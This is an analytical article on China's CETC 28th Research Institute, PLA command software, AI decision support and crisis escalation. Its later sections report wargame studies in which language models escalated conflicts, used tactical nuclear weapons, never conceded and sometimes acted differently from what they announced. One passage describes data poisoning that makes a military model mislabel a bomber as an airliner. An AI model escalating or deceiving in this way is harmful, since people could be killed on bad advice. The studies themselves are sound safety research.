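# The CETC 28th Research Institute in debates over military AI, automated command and escalation risk

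## What is the 28th Institute, and what does its decision-support work do?

The 28th Research Institute is an engineering institute in Nanjing that belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group. It develops command information systems, the networks and software that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses to gather information, display the situation and transmit orders. It has also worked on air traffic control, road traffic and office software for civilian customers.

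The institute comes up in debates about military AI because command systems carry information from sensors to the officer who decides. Adding AI to such a system changes what the officer sees, which options he is given and how long he has to choose. Western analysts watch the institute's exhibits, its engineers' papers and its joint laboratory with the internet company Baidu for signs of how much of that choice the PLA intends to leave to software.

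### Names, relatives and record

The institute has several English names. OpenSanctions, a database that compiles government watchlists, copies "CETC 28", "NRIEE" and "Nanjing Institute of Electronic Engineering" from US and Taiwanese export-control lists. NRIEE stands for Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering. 莱斯信息's *2024年年度报告* (2025), the annual report of Nanjing LES Information Technology, a listed software firm within CETC, confirms that this is the 28th Institute. Its glossary entry for the institute includes the Chinese name that NRIEE translates. *Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology*, a page in the Federation of American Scientists' guide to Chinese contractors, covers a different body with a similar name, the 14th Institute, which is also in Nanjing and develops radars.

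Nanjing LES sells civilian command systems. CETC controls it through another subsidiary, and its office is on the same Nanjing road as one of the institute's addresses. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Model Company*, CETC's institutes use commercial subsidiaries to bring their research to market and to arrange partnerships between the PLA, universities and electronics firms. Nanjing University's *Collaborative Innovation Center of Novel Software Technology and Industrialization* lists both the institute and Nanjing LES among its partners. Chinese policy calls this exchange military-civil fusion, which means bringing civilian technology and firms into defence work, and the reverse.

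The institute was operating by 1990, when it passed an inspection for military production, according to a brochure by the 28th Research Institute (1996) that US Air Force intelligence translated. The brochure shows that the institute's work on decision support predates modern AI. It lists "auxiliary decisions" among the functions of the institute's army command systems, next to intelligence processing and simulation exercises. The institute offered expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists, and was researching computer help for strategic decisions. It also sold hotel management software, and reported that its adaptive traffic lights had cut driving delays in part of Nanjing by 16 percent.

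Its engineers publish in the Chinese journal *Command Information Systems and Technology*. Elsa Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, a study of PLA command for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, cites a 2024 article there by two of them on large AI models. She also cites authors in the same issue from the National Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering, which she describes as a PLA laboratory. Zhejiang Online (2016) reported that Liu Zhong, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, was given the task of building that laboratory in 2006. A post there therefore does not prove that an author has ties to the 28th Institute. Outsiders have trouble learning about such laboratories. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025) profiles 98 laboratories in the top military tier and reports finding less public information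 on those run by the military than on those run by universities or state companies.

### From command automation to the integrated command platform

The PLA first called this field command automation. Work began in 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai decided on a pilot project in the missile force. In 1978 the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, extended the effort to the other forces. Progress was uneven, and according to Zhejiang Online, PLA artillery units still calculated with slide rules and pocket calculators at the time of the 1991 Gulf War.

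Kania judges that the early projects succeeded as proofs of concept but left the PLA with fragmented systems that shared little information across the services. The institute's brochure is consistent with this judgement, as it lists separate command systems for army formations, coastal defence, airports and harbours.

The remedy was the integrated command platform, which *Enabling Information-Based System of System Operations* (Pollpeter, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes as a common computing base on which units of different services could store, process and exchange information. The 61st Research Institute of the General Staff Department, a military body, started work on it in 2003 and took six years. About 8,000 people from more than 300 military units and research organizations took part. Earlier projects had run into trouble mainly because developers did not know what officers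 needed and officers could not tell them, so the team worked through more than 1,000 requirements documents before development began. The 61st Institute then built the common core and left each service to develop its own applications on top of it.

These sources do not establish what part, if any, the 28th Institute played in building the platform. Pollpeter and colleagues name only one CETC body, the 15th Institute, as a probable major partner and never mention the 28th. The 28th had army command systems in its catalogue, so it would have been an obvious supplier of applications, but that is a guess. A complaint in their account suggests otherwise. The deputy commander of the Nanjing Military Region said the local electronics industry could not understand the platform's military requirements, and researchers from the 61st Institute had to guide the work, though he may or may not have meant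 the 28th.

Units also complained that the platform had poor tools for collecting, searching and analysing information, and that it lacked backup lines. It could move data between services, but staff officers still did most of the interpretation.

### How a command information system works

A command and control system consists mostly of software, and people do much of the work inside it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Research on digital twin for command and control system* that this makes a faithful digital copy hard to build, because the copy has to imitate the commanders' behaviour as well as the programs and communication links. These systems are usually designed around a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA).

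Suppose a coastal radar detects an unknown aircraft 200 kilometres away, flying towards a naval base at 900 kilometres an hour. The missile battery guarding the base has to fire before the aircraft comes within 50 kilometres. The aircraft covers 15 kilometres a minute, so the defenders have ten minutes to fire.

The system collects reports from that radar, from a second radar and a ship, and from the day's civil flight plans, then fuses them into one picture. Two radars will place the same aircraft at slightly different points, so the software has to work out whether two dots are one aircraft or two. It also has to work out whether the aircraft gives the coded reply that friendly ones give. The commander and his staff see the fused picture on a shared display and draw up courses of action: send a fighter to look, call the aircraft by radio, ready the battery, or wait. They compare how long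 each option takes, how risky it is, and what it leaves undefended. The commander chooses, and the system sends his order to the battery or the airfield. New radar reports show whether the order had the intended effect, and if it did not, the cycle repeats with less time available.

*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same sequence in a sample answer for a command-and-control language model, in which the commander analyses the opponent, judges the situation and draws up a plan before making a decision. CETC also sells a small version of the chain. Huanqiu's *中国电科推出军民用网信体系,突出整体解决方案输出能力*, a Chinese news report on the group's air-show stand, describes a counter-drone system for export that joins command, detection and strike equipment to find, track, identify and intercept a target.

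AI can be used at every step. It can match radar tracks, guess an aircraft's type and purpose from the way it flies, pair weapons with targets, draft the order and assess the damage. If the staff needs seven of the ten minutes to combine the reports and prepare options, the commander has three left. If software does that work in one minute, he has nine, though his superiors may demand a decision sooner or the enemy may act first.

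### What changes as software does more

Even software that only filters information can shape a commander's choice without having any authority to fire. For example, a program might hide 185 of 200 air tracks because it classifies them as airliners. The commander still makes every decision, but he will not see an attacker that the program has misclassified as an airliner. An airliner wrongly left on the screen will look more suspicious because only 15 tracks remain.

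Suppose the software also recommends actions. It marks the aircraft as hostile and lists "fire the battery" as the first option. The commander has to approve, and a careful one will ask what evidence supports the label. With three minutes left, he may just agree. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias". To check the label properly, the commander needs information that did not pass through the same program, such as a radio reply from the pilot or a visual identification by a nearby fighter.

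The largest change comes when the software acts unless someone stops it. For example, it announces that the battery will fire in thirty seconds unless an officer presses a button. If the officer does nothing, the battery fires, which it would not have done under the earlier arrangement. A cut telephone line, distraction or indecision therefore has the same effect as consent.

Military writers classify these arrangements by the human's role. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot act without his approval. He is *on the loop* if it acts by itself while he watches and can intervene. He is *out of the loop* if it selects and carries out the action without him, or too fast for him to intervene. The labels show who authorizes an action but don't measure how well he understands it. The commander with the filtered screen, for example, is in the loop throughout. Much of what people call AI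 decision support, meaning software that assesses or recommends while a person formally decides, keeps a human in the loop. Automated command, in which software makes choices that a commander or staff officer used to make, can begin within such systems when a program takes over staff work such as sorting tracks.

The institute and a related civilian company, Nanjing LES, have built systems at several of these levels. In the 1990s the 28th Research Institute sold equipment that extracts targets from radar signals in automatic, semi-automatic or manual mode, so an operator could choose how much of the work to automate. Nanjing LES bases its civilian products on the OODA cycle, which its glossary defines as a design concept for military command information systems. Its air traffic software warns controllers of possible collisions, and its flow-management software helps them work out how to limit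 traffic. Its traffic-light system automatically sets the timing of signals across a whole district, though control-centre staff can override it. One roadside unit can generate its own signal plan after it loses its network connection. These products show that the company's engineers can build systems with varying degrees of automation, but they are poor evidence of what the PLA would allow a missile battery to do, because a badly timed traffic light does far less harm than a mistaken missile launch.

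### Why the PLA wants such tools

Chinese planners describe military modernization as moving from mechanization to informatization (networks and data) and then to *intelligentization* (AI). Kania traces the debate about AI in command to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at Go. That year the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for AI in joint command decisions, and national plans backed the idea from 2017. The National University of Defense Technology later developed decision-support programs called War Skull, which the PLA could try out in wargames.

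PLA writers are interested in this work because they expect combat to become too fast for people to handle without machine help, and because they see AI as a chance to overtake the United States after decades of catching up. CETC's chief scientist, Lan Yushi, has made the supplier's case for command information systems, calling them a smart "brain" that multiplies a force's effectiveness.

The PLA also has doubts about its own officers. From 2015 its leaders, including Xi Jinping, complained of the "five incapables": some commanders could not judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA's direct response was to put commanders through exercises against specialized opposing forces and revise the teaching at its National Defense University. Kania thinks the progress is real, though PLA commentators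 still write that the problem is not fully solved.

Decision software has an obvious appeal for an army with that list. Fusion and display help officers judge a situation, and ready-made courses of action help them decide. The software is less suited to the end of the list, because a program trained on exercises and wargames is least reliable when something happens that they did not contain. The commanders who would gain most from a recommendation are also the least able to notice when it is wrong, because they cannot judge the situation for themselves.

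Kania found PLA writers more pragmatic about human control than their American and NATO counterparts. They asked which mix of human and machine would bring an advantage, and were less inclined to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. This does not mean they wanted to remove humans. Liu Guozhi, who then directed the Commission's science and technology body, predicted in 2016 that a composite of human and machine would be the highest form of future intelligence, and PLA wargaming experts accept that a real battlefield is far more complex and uncertain than a game. In 2022 two writers in the *PLA Daily*, Nie Xiaoli and Wang Zhe, warned of a "cocoon room effect", in which a learning algorithm narrows a commander's view of the battle by feeding him increasingly uniform information. This can happen even when the commander still gives every order.

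## What do analysts infer from its work, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of what outsiders know about the 28th Institute's recent work on AI comes from a ceremony in 2018, an exhibit and a journal article in 2024, and notices of five contracts. Analysts cite these as signs that the PLA wants to use AI in command. There is little doubt that it does, since the PLA's Joint Staff Department asked for this in 2016. It is harder to tell how far the work has progressed and how much a commander would leave to the software.

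Analysts need separate evidence for each step from research to product, purchase, deployment and delegated authority. For example, the institute's engineers might publish a paper on a program that recommends when a coastal missile battery should fire. The institute may never turn the idea into a product. If it does, the PLA may decline to buy it, or may buy one copy and keep it in a test centre. A unit that receives the program may use it only in exercises, and even a unit that relies on it in operations may still require an officer to approve every launch.

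### The laboratory with Baidu

In January 2018 the institute and Baidu founded the Intelligent Command and Control Technologies Joint Laboratory. According to a Chinese announcement from that month, cited by Kania, the lab aimed to make command information systems more "intelligentized" through big data, AI and cloud computing. Western readers heard of it in November through the *Financial Times*. OZY's *China's 'Civil-Military Fusion' Has Washington Worried* (2018) carries the opening of that story. Mao Yongqing, the head of the institute, and Yin Shiming, Baidu's vice president for cloud computing, unveiled a plaque in Nanjing. Mao praised the deal as military-civil fusion in practice. Yin said the partners should link "computing, data and logic resources" to advance the use of AI in defence.

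The newspaper used the ceremony to illustrate a policy that alarmed Western governments and had helped to harden President Trump's approach to China. Kania is more cautious, writing that the partners "reportedly" set up the laboratory and counting it among several partnerships and displays that hint at the direction of development.

The leaders' public statements at the ceremony are good evidence of the two organizations' intent but poor evidence of anything later, because the quoted remarks mention no product, budget or deadline. Yin ran Baidu's cloud business, so the company may have been offering computing power and data tools as much as programs that plan battles. Kania, writing seven years after the ceremony, still describes only the laboratory's founding and stated purpose. Outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory produced little or its work is secret.

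Retellings also exaggerated the story. CCAS's *CHINA-MILITARY-CIVIL FUSION*, a short Indian summary of the *Financial Times* article, is subtitled "PLA and Baidu join up for AI" and describes CETC as part of the PLA. CETC is only a supplier to the PLA, and a supplier may open a laboratory hoping for orders that its customer has not yet placed, so the plaque does not prove that the PLA itself had made a commitment.

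On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon released an updated Section 1260H list of Chinese companies it considers supporters of military-civil fusion. The list now includes Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker BYD, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The administration had first released it in February but quickly withdrew it ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, so diplomacy affected the timing. The designation covers Baidu as a company and isn't evidence of whether the Nanjing laboratory ever delivered a working system.

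### Exhibits and papers

At the Zhuhai airshow in 2024, the institute exhibited a "multi-domain joint combat command and control system". According to Kania, its promoters said it could integrate and process intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources and give commanders intelligent assistance. This is the clearest public sign that the institute has gone beyond researching AI decision support and wants to sell it.

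It is unclear how much of it worked, because a stand at a trade show can hold a finished system, a prototype or a recorded demonstration. Kania's source is a Chinese news article celebrating exhibitors from Jiangsu, the province around Nanjing, and such articles usually repeat the exhibitor's description. CETC had used grander language at the 2018 show, where it displayed an "intelligentized operations mission system" that could supposedly learn independently and sum up combat experience. That description doesn't show what data the system learned from, or how well it would have performed compared with a competent staff officer.

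CETC also uses air shows to find foreign customers for products such as its counter-drone system, so an exhibit may differ from what Chinese units receive. Kania thinks the industry's development work is almost certainly more extensive than what it displays. She is probably right, since few armies would show their best command system in public. But the hidden work remains uncertain, and its possible existence does not make the exhibited system any more advanced.

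Two engineers at the institute, Sun Xuyun and Yao Wei, wrote the journal article, whose title translates as "Exploration of Large Model Technology Application for Intelligentized Operations". Kania cites it as an example of growing interest in military versions of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which could speed up the OODA cycle. She reports no trial of a system based on it. An article in the same issue, from the PLA's information systems laboratory, has a similarly tentative title, which refers to an "application conception" for command agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Other PLA researchers have suggested that several such agents could work together in future command systems. Hu Xiaofeng, a wargaming expert at the PLA's National Defense University, expected ChatGPT to be useful for data analysis and decision support.

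So the institute's engineers were thinking about the same things as many others in their field. This is evidence of research, and one would expect a maker of command systems to study language models in 2024. Kania expected the models' limitations to persist on real battlefields and warned that their errors are hard to detect without careful checking. Language models have improved a lot since she wrote in June 2025, so neither the article nor her warning is a reliable guide to what the institute could build at the end of 2026.

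Readers can infer too much from a paper like this. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that researchers at a PLA university had tested a military AI system with Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. Investors took this as proof of a link between Baidu and the PLA, and the company's Hong Kong shares fell by more than a tenth in a day. Baidu replied that the researchers had used functions open to any member of the public, and that it had no business collaboration with them or their university. The paper showed that military researchers were experimenting with commercial chatbots, but not that Baidu had helped them. In the case of the Nanjing laboratory, Baidu did agree to help, but the results are missing.

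### Five contracts

Contracts are better evidence than exhibits because the buyer has committed money. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CETC won 90 of the contracts, the most of any state-owned company. The 28th Institute, listed in the study as NRIEE, won five.

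The count of 90 contracts is weak evidence about the 28th Institute, because McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent company. CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Its 54th Institute alone won seven contracts, including one for a drone-control simulator.

The study gives the value of two of the 28th Institute's five PLA contracts. One, worth $1.5 million, was for integrating a big-data application and developing its general support modules. The other, worth $5.1 million, was for an information system to combine and use large amounts of data. Neither was for another integrated command platform. Both were worth well over the average for state-owned companies' contracts in the dataset, which was about $750,000.

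Whether the two contracts involved AI depends on the definition. McFaul and colleagues counted any non-medical project that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that may support them, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. They first searched for notices containing terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "cluster" and "Internet of Things". They then checked the project titles against a second list, which includes "big data", "server" and "experiment", and had a language model judge each notice separately. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. This is a sensible way to avoid missing relevant contracts, but it could also count a contract for a large database that uses no machine learning.

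Neither title mentions advice to a commander. Other suppliers won contracts whose titles do suggest decision support. The voice-recognition firm iFlytek Digital won one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", and Northwestern Polytechnical University received close to $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". The institute's link to decision support is indirect. McFaul and colleagues note that its contracts resemble the products on its website, where it advertises data fusion and aids to military decision-making. Programs that recommend actions need well-organized data, but archives do too, so the contract titles alone don't show that the institute was building decision support.

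The sample probably misses some of the institute's work. It contains no classified documents and lacks a set of notices from the first four months of 2023. More than a quarter of the notices give no value. McFaul and colleagues say they cannot claim that the sample represents all of the PLA's AI purchases. They add that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only and single-source contracts. The institute has supplied the PLA for decades and is likely to have such access already, so the count of five is best read as a minimum.

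US officials made a more serious allegation in December 2022, when they added the institute to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. They described the institute as active in developing, making and acquiring AI chips for China's military modernization, and they may have evidence they have not published. If they are right, the institute was seeking the hardware for modern AI before any of the five contracts, though such chips can run many programs besides ones that advise commanders.

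### From purchase to deployment

The PLA's requests for bids give a better idea of what it wants, although they cover the whole force rather than this institute. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to predict political developments. At least one was meant to help commanders plan a response to major events at home or abroad. Another was for a system that would match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. The PLA also wanted to use commercial language models, including DeepSeek's.

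These documents are stronger evidence of demand than a trade-show exhibit, because a military buyer wrote down what it needed. The documents are weaker evidence of results, because Probasco and colleagues do not know whether the requests produced workable systems that the PLA adopted. They think many of the requests were trials or prototypes, since most had small budgets and many allowed only three to six months for the work. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

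Other researchers will find the study hard to check. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to the individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to ask for them. They did not count how many requests concerned each military task, so their work does not show how large a share involved decision support. They also included some requests about space in which they could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations.

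The PLA published the requests partly to reach firms outside the traditional defence industry. An institute like the 28th might therefore be building the main system while newcomers compete for the experiments. Its small number of public contracts would be consistent with either that arrangement or a modest role.

The best recent survey on deployment is by Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026) at CNA, an American research organization. They studied Chinese writing on "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Almost half of the articles they identified reported civilian government or military funding. Most of the material was conceptual work on how to build, model and measure such chains. They also found some evidence of technology in development, including patents. They found no detailed account of the PLA using "kill webs", which connect many sensors and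 weapons by several alternative routes. The closest evidence was simulations and a brief defence ministry statement about optimizing kill chains in exercises.

A survey of journals is weak evidence about whether the PLA has deployed the technology, because journals publish concepts, which are less sensitive than operating procedures. Welch and colleagues make this point, and add that statements by the Pentagon and by leaders of the US Space Force suggest China is further along than its publications show. Those officials can draw on secret intelligence, so they may be better informed, but outsiders can't test what they say. Even so, Welch and colleagues judge that Chinese researchers' ambitions far exceed the capabilities the PLA has demonstrated.

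Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), an earlier CSET study, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found that Chinese specialists also had doubts. They worried about poor military data, insecure networks and inadequate testing, and questioned whether commanders could trust the results. The articles describe an earlier generation of AI, and better models will have eased some of the technical problems. They do less to fix the shortage of data, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has little recent combat data to train them on.

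### Who would make the decision?

Proof that a unit used the institute's software would not show who had the authority to make decisions. Kania's view that the PLA is pragmatic about human control, while valuing the human element, rests mainly on what Chinese officers and researchers have published. Their writing is a reasonable guide to how they think about the problem, but it is less useful for predicting what a headquarters would do with only minutes to decide. The PLA also wants both tight central command at the strategic level and more initiative from officers at the front, and these aims are in tension. Software could support either one, by carrying the centre's preferences down to every battery or by giving a junior officer enough information to act alone.

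The PLA's public requests offer a little evidence about where in the targeting process it wants help. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and timing, engaging, and assessing the damage. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the targeting requests concerned the first three steps and a few concerned damage assessment, while the choice to strike was largely absent. This is consistent with the PLA wanting machines to inform its officers, but also with it keeping its most sensitive projects out of public tenders.

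Some requests imply that software will make choices, whatever the PLA's policy on human control. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. No officer can steer 80 aircraft individually, so the software has to work out much of the detail after he sets the mission and the limits. Software would also make choices in what Welch and colleagues call a "kill mesh", a network with so many possible routes from sensor to weapon that an algorithm has to pick the sequence. They note that such a network is more resilient than a simple chain but may be less predictable. An officer could approve a strike without knowing which sensor had identified the target.

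The most striking Chinese example of software in command comes from the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, not the 28th Institute. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers there had built an "AI commander" that replaces the most senior officer in large computer wargames and makes his decisions without human help. They wanted it because real senior commanders are too few and too busy to play the many games that planners need. The program was confined to the laboratory, and the Communist Party's insistence on its own control of the armed forces is an obstacle to putting such a program in command of real troops. None of the 28th Institute's known exhibits, articles or contracts describes anything comparable.

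## How could AI in command make a crisis more dangerous?

Software can make a crisis worse without having a commander's authority, by changing what he believes or how long he thinks he has to act. Analysts worry about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe although neither side intended it. They also worry about the loss of crisis stability, a condition in which neither side feels pressed to strike first. Their arguments concern AI in any military or in the PLA as a whole, and none relies on a known product of the 28th Institute. There is little public evidence that the PLA uses such software in operations.

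### Speed and trust

James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, argued in 2023 that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide and make the reasoning behind a machine's advice hard to follow. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Johnson thought these effects could upset the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on.

Suppose both sides in the coastal missile battery example now have software that prepares options in one minute instead of seven. Officers on each side know that the other can act sooner. They start to fear that they will lose the battery or the aircraft during a long check, so they check less. One of them fires on a patrol plane that has strayed off course. The other side sees an unprovoked attack and has just as little time to decide how to respond.

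Defenders of the software can reply that it saves the commander minutes he can spend calling the pilot or his superiors. This is convincing when the deadline depends on distance, but less so when it depends on how fast the enemy acts, because the enemy's software has shortened that deadline too. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, call demands to restrict such tools premature, but accept that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow things down until tempers cool.

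Extra time to decide also does little good if the commander simply accepts what the system recommends. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that people may come to carry out an AI adviser's proposals with so little thought that the adviser is effectively in charge. Probasco and colleagues think Chinese over-reliance on decision support could make miscalculation more likely. The PLA's low opinion of its own officers may add to the problem, because an officer whose superiors already doubt his judgement takes a risk if he overrules the system but can blame it if he follows its advice and is wrong.

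Officers also make mistakes without software, so a program that errs less often than they do will reduce the total number of mistakes even if they accept everything it recommends. For a common task, such as telling airliners from military aircraft, a unit can compare the program's error rate with the officers' over thousands of flights, but it can't do that for a surprise attack, which may never have happened before.

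### Why most alarms about a rare attack are false

In a hypothetical example, a warning tool detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet periods, and an attack occurs in one period in 10,000. Over a million periods, the tool would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give false alarms in 9,999 of the 999,900 quiet periods. Of its 10,098 alarms, 99 would be correct, or about 1 percent. An officer who knows only that the tool detects 99 percent of attacks may believe almost every alarm.

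A second sensor of the same quality can help a great deal, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Warning arrangement | Attacks detected, out of 100 | False alarms in a million periods | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors, when both must sound | 98 | About 100 | About 50% |
| Two sensors that always make the same mistakes | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |

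Adding the second sensor means missing one more attack. Most real pairs of sensors fall between the last two rows. Even a radar and a satellite will share mistakes if one program interprets the data from both, or if the same decoy fools both.

AI could improve these numbers. If better software cut false alarms to 0.01 percent of quiet periods and still detected 99 percent of attacks, a single alarm would be right about half the time, which is as good as adding the independent sensor. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) reports that some participants in the Western debate expect benefits of this kind, because AI could analyse warning data faster and more accurately. But the improvement would be hard to verify. Engineers can count false alarms over years of peace, but those counts may not apply in a crisis, when both sides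 fly more patrols and jam each other's radars even without an attack. To estimate how many real attacks the software would detect, engineers have to rely mostly on simulations.

An alarm is also more likely to be correct when a crisis has made an attack more likely. If the danger rises until an attack occurs in one period in 100, an alarm from the original tool will be correct half the time. Leaders are therefore right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, as long as the danger really has risen. If they believe it has risen because of an earlier false alarm, that mistake will lead them to trust the next alarm too much.

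### Signals, secrecy and sabotage

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects the risk of escalation to rise if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, because the other side would not understand how it forms decisions or what data they rest on. Suppose a Chinese destroyer points its fire-control radar at an American ship. The American captain can't tell whether Beijing ordered this, the Chinese captain decided on it, or a program recommended it. He would like to respond differently in each case, but he has to prepare for the worst, and his preparations look threatening to the destroyer's crew.

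Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders might turn to AI-enabled command to bypass people whose loyalty they doubt. Foreign governments would then have fewer people whose reactions they could hope to predict. However, the PLA's decisions are already hard for outsiders to read, and a program might be more consistent than a tired officer. Nouwens also describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect, held back by poor data, unreliable results and political risk.

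Chinese software could also misread American behaviour. The forecasting software that the PLA has requested would draw on news, social media and business data. Probasco and colleagues conclude that if China comes to rely on such tools, the United States will need new ways of sending military and diplomatic signals. For example, Washington might move an aircraft carrier away from Taiwan to calm a crisis, only for a rumour to spread online that the carrier is taking up an attack position. If thousands of accounts repeated the rumour and the software counted each post as separate evidence, it would raise its estimate of the likelihood of an attack. Chinese forces might then go on alert, and Washington might conclude that Beijing had rejected its gesture. Fake videos could make this worse, and the PLA has requested tools to produce and detect them.

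People misread events even without AI. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident. Beijing at first believed the attack was deliberate, and Kania notes that some in the PLA still describe it that way. A program that assembled the evidence of a targeting error might have helped, but one trained on Chinese commentary of the time might have repeated the accusation and attached a confidence score.

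Kania argues that rivalry gives both countries reasons to develop ways of sabotaging AI, such as data poisoning, and that these could cause escalation. Data poisoning means adding corrupted examples to the data a program learns from. An intruder might label a bomber's radar tracks as an airliner's, so that the program misidentifies the bomber during an attack. There is also a danger if the sabotage is discovered. A country that finds corrupted data during a crisis can't know what else the intruder has changed. It may take the intrusion for preparation for war and strike while it still trusts some of its systems. It would have grounds for suspicion, since PLA theorists expect an enemy's command and sensor networks to be the main targets in a war.

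Militaries jammed radars and broke into networks long before modern AI. A force can limit the damage from such attacks by keeping clean copies of its data and a manual backup. Officers who know that data can be poisoned may also trust the system's reports less. That helps when a report is false, but it may lead them to dismiss a true warning or a true report that the enemy is standing down.

### Language models in war games

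Since 2024, researchers have used war games to find out whether language models recommend escalation. The studies described here tested general commercial or open models of the kind the PLA has asked suppliers to adapt, not the 28th Institute's systems.

In the 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues gave one model control of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model worked out the consequences. The researchers tested five models, all now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

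Elbaum and Panter repeated the game to see whether users could reduce the escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain, and ran each setting ten times. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. In a separate test, instructing the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

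So a few dozen words of instruction can matter a great deal. But this is only partly reassuring, because an officer who wants bold options can write the opposite instruction. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their other goals, and a military that thinks a cautious setting will make it lose is unlikely to leave it on.

Payne's 2026 study used more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64 to 86 percent of its games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

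GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This fits the worry about time pressure, though Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. The game also included accidents, in which the computer replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and the opponent could not tell. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out war. One of those choices was an expanded nuclear campaign that the model had described as "strictly limited to military targets".

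In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the largest of these tests, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers.

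The models' inconsistency is a bigger problem for a commander. All five of a model's answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, which appears in the PLA's requests, the figure was 42 percent. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might bring different advice. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, so a lower setting would probably make them more consistent, but not necessarily more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

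The most cautious model was Baidu's ERNIE, at 8 percent, while another Chinese model, GLM, had the highest rate, so the Chinese models were not consistently more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues tested the general ERNIE model, so its result is not evidence about Baidu's laboratory with the 28th Institute. They also asked questions only in English, whereas a PLA system would presumably work in Chinese, and language can affect the results. They report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, the finding behind *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

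Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', so their results do not show whether people would do better. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models playing a US–China crisis were more aggressive than national security experts. That experiment does not show what an expert would do with advice from a model, which is how a military is most likely to use one.

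### Nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. The PLA's command automation began with a 1973 pilot in the Second Artillery Force, which ran China's nuclear missiles. Computers therefore have a long history in Chinese missile command, but that does not mean modern AI has a role in it. Kania's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (2019) offers only an initial assessment of how the PLA might use new technologies in NC3, based on the PLA's objectives and research.

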